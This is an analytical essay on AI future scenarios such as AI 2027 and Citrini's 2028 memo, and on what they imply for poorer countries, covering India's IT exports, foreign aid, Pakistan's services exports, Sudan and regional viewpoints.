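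The president might not be safe from China. If the police and the ministries depended on Chinese servers, China could see the same information they did and switch the servers off. This is close to what happens to Russia in Clingendael's "White Flag Festival".

A Chinese lead would also change which countries had a powerful patron. Pakistan, which buys most of its imported weapons from China, might get better military AI than India. Japan and South Korea would be allied with the United States in second place, and might build their own nuclear weapons if they doubted its protection. Which country leads may matter more to these countries than how large its lead is.

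### Weak states with rich citizens

The six outcomes used to classify the scenarios measure a state's power, which can move in the opposite direction from its citizens' living standards. North Korea has nuclear weapons and decides its own security policy, but its people are very poor. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, almost every state loses its independence while its people become much better off. A Dane might reasonably prefer that outcome to living in a poorer but independent Denmark.

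The difficulty is how the money would reach people outside the US. *AI 2027* compares America in 2029 to a poor country on top of giant oil fields, because its government gets nearly all its revenue from taxing or nationalising the AI companies. Americans would have a legal claim to their basic income, or at least a vote on it. Kenya's government cannot tax OpenBrain, so Kenyans would depend largely on foreign aid.

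The end of poverty in *AI 2027* requires a large political change as well as fast growth, and the scenario does not describe how that change comes about. Developing countries have about 6.7 billion people. Giving each of them $1,000 a year, slightly less than the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day, would cost the US roughly $6.7 trillion a year. If the American economy had grown tenfold, to about $300 trillion, this would take a little over 2 per cent of it. The US could easily afford that, but it is about ten times the share of national income that it gave in aid before the cuts of 2025.

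### India's exports in 2028

*AI 2027* mentions lower-income countries only in single sentences. "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis" (February 2026), by the American investment research firm Citrini Research and Alap Shah, gives a much more specific account of how AI might hurt one such country. It is written as a memo from June 2028. An OODA Loop article of the same title reproduces the preface, which calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction".

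India suffers in the scenario because its computer services companies sell the work of programmers who cost far less than Americans, and AI coding agents come to cost little more than the electricity to run them. According to the passage as reprinted by Pakistan Link, clients of TCS, Infosys and Wipro cancel more and more contracts through 2027, and the rupee falls by 18 per cent against the dollar. India then begins "preliminary discussions" with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), as My Stock Market Stories (2026) also recounts.

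Citrini's figure of more than $200 billion a year for the industry's exports is sound. Sahi, an Indian broker, puts them at $224 billion in the 2025 financial year, with 54 per cent going to the US. But the passage also calls these exports the largest contributor to India's current account surplus. India usually runs a deficit, which was about $23 billion that year.

Clients in the scenario also demand 30 per cent discounts when they renew their contracts. If all of them got one, India would lose about $67 billion a year, nearly three times its deficit. That would be a serious blow, but India had more than $600 billion in foreign reserves in 2025, and the rupee fell by about a fifth in the summer of 2013 without an IMF loan. India would probably need the IMF only if investors also pulled out their money.

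Citadel Securities, an American trading firm, rejected the whole scenario as ignorant of basic macroeconomics (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*). Events since February give some support to both sides. ThePrint describes slowing export growth, weaker house prices in India's technology cities and pressure on the rupee, and attributes them partly to AI. It adds that a cheaper rupee and new trade agreements could help Indian factories compete with Vietnam and Bangladesh.

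Pakistan's exports of computer services reached $4.18 billion in the eleven months to May 2026, about 20 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Daily Times' *IT exports surpass $4 billion for first time* (2026). Cheap coding agents had evidently not destroyed demand for foreign programmers by then. But Pakistan's exports are only about a fiftieth of India's, so they could grow for a while even in a shrinking market.

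In Citrini's scenario, India is harmed by AI that is cheap and available to everyone, so a guarantee of access would not prevent the damage. India could still lose some of its independence. It would have fewer dollars to spend on foreign chips and models, and a loan from the IMF, where the US has the largest vote, would come with conditions.

India is also better protected than many poorer countries, which have smaller reserves and fewer industries to fall back on. Some of these countries, including Sudan, are already at war. According to Kempkey and colleagues, six outside states are involved in Sudan, and Russian and American naval forces are operating close to each other. Even if Sudan did not matter to the AI race, armies that wanted to test new weapons could still do so there.

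Drones show how quickly such weapons can spread. Mexican cartels carried out 5 drone attacks in 2020, 233 in 2022, and 260 in the first half of 2023. Kempkey and colleagues point out that human skill, not knowledge of AI, has spread from war zones so far. They ask mainly whether smaller wars could lead to a great-power war, catastrophic terrorism or a loss of control over AI. They set aside the direct harm to people in those wars because earlier research has measured it. Readers therefore learn little, even from a study of neglected conflicts, about how AI would change life for the Sudanese.

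### Scenarios from elsewhere

The scenarios in wide circulation come mostly from the US and Europe. The Ottawa workshop behind *AI National Security Scenarios* is an exception.

Two Indian publications start from the economy. *Technology Services Reimagination Ahead* (2026), by the government think tank NITI Aayog, is a roadmap for the industry that suffers in Citrini's scenario. It treats AI as a turning point for this industry, which has created millions of jobs, but does not depict a world with AGI. The economist Raghavendra (2026) traces India's economic anxiety to a fear that the world economy is reorganising around AI and imported intellectual property. He wants India to put more of its savings, including gold, into public investment, and to help AI spread through the economy.

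Raghavendra also points to Malaysia, Thailand and the Philippines, where electronics exporters pulled far ahead of small firms and domestic services. A country that hosted American data centres could repeat this pattern, with a few rich companies and little change for everyone else. That country would still count as a success on a measure of national computing power, like the one in *AI 2040*.

African, Latin American, Japanese and Korean scenarios may exist in other languages or in unpublished government files. They would be a check on the American ones, because their authors would have to decide what their own governments do when the US stops sharing its best models. A Japanese author, for instance, would find it hard to leave out the American bases on Okinawa.
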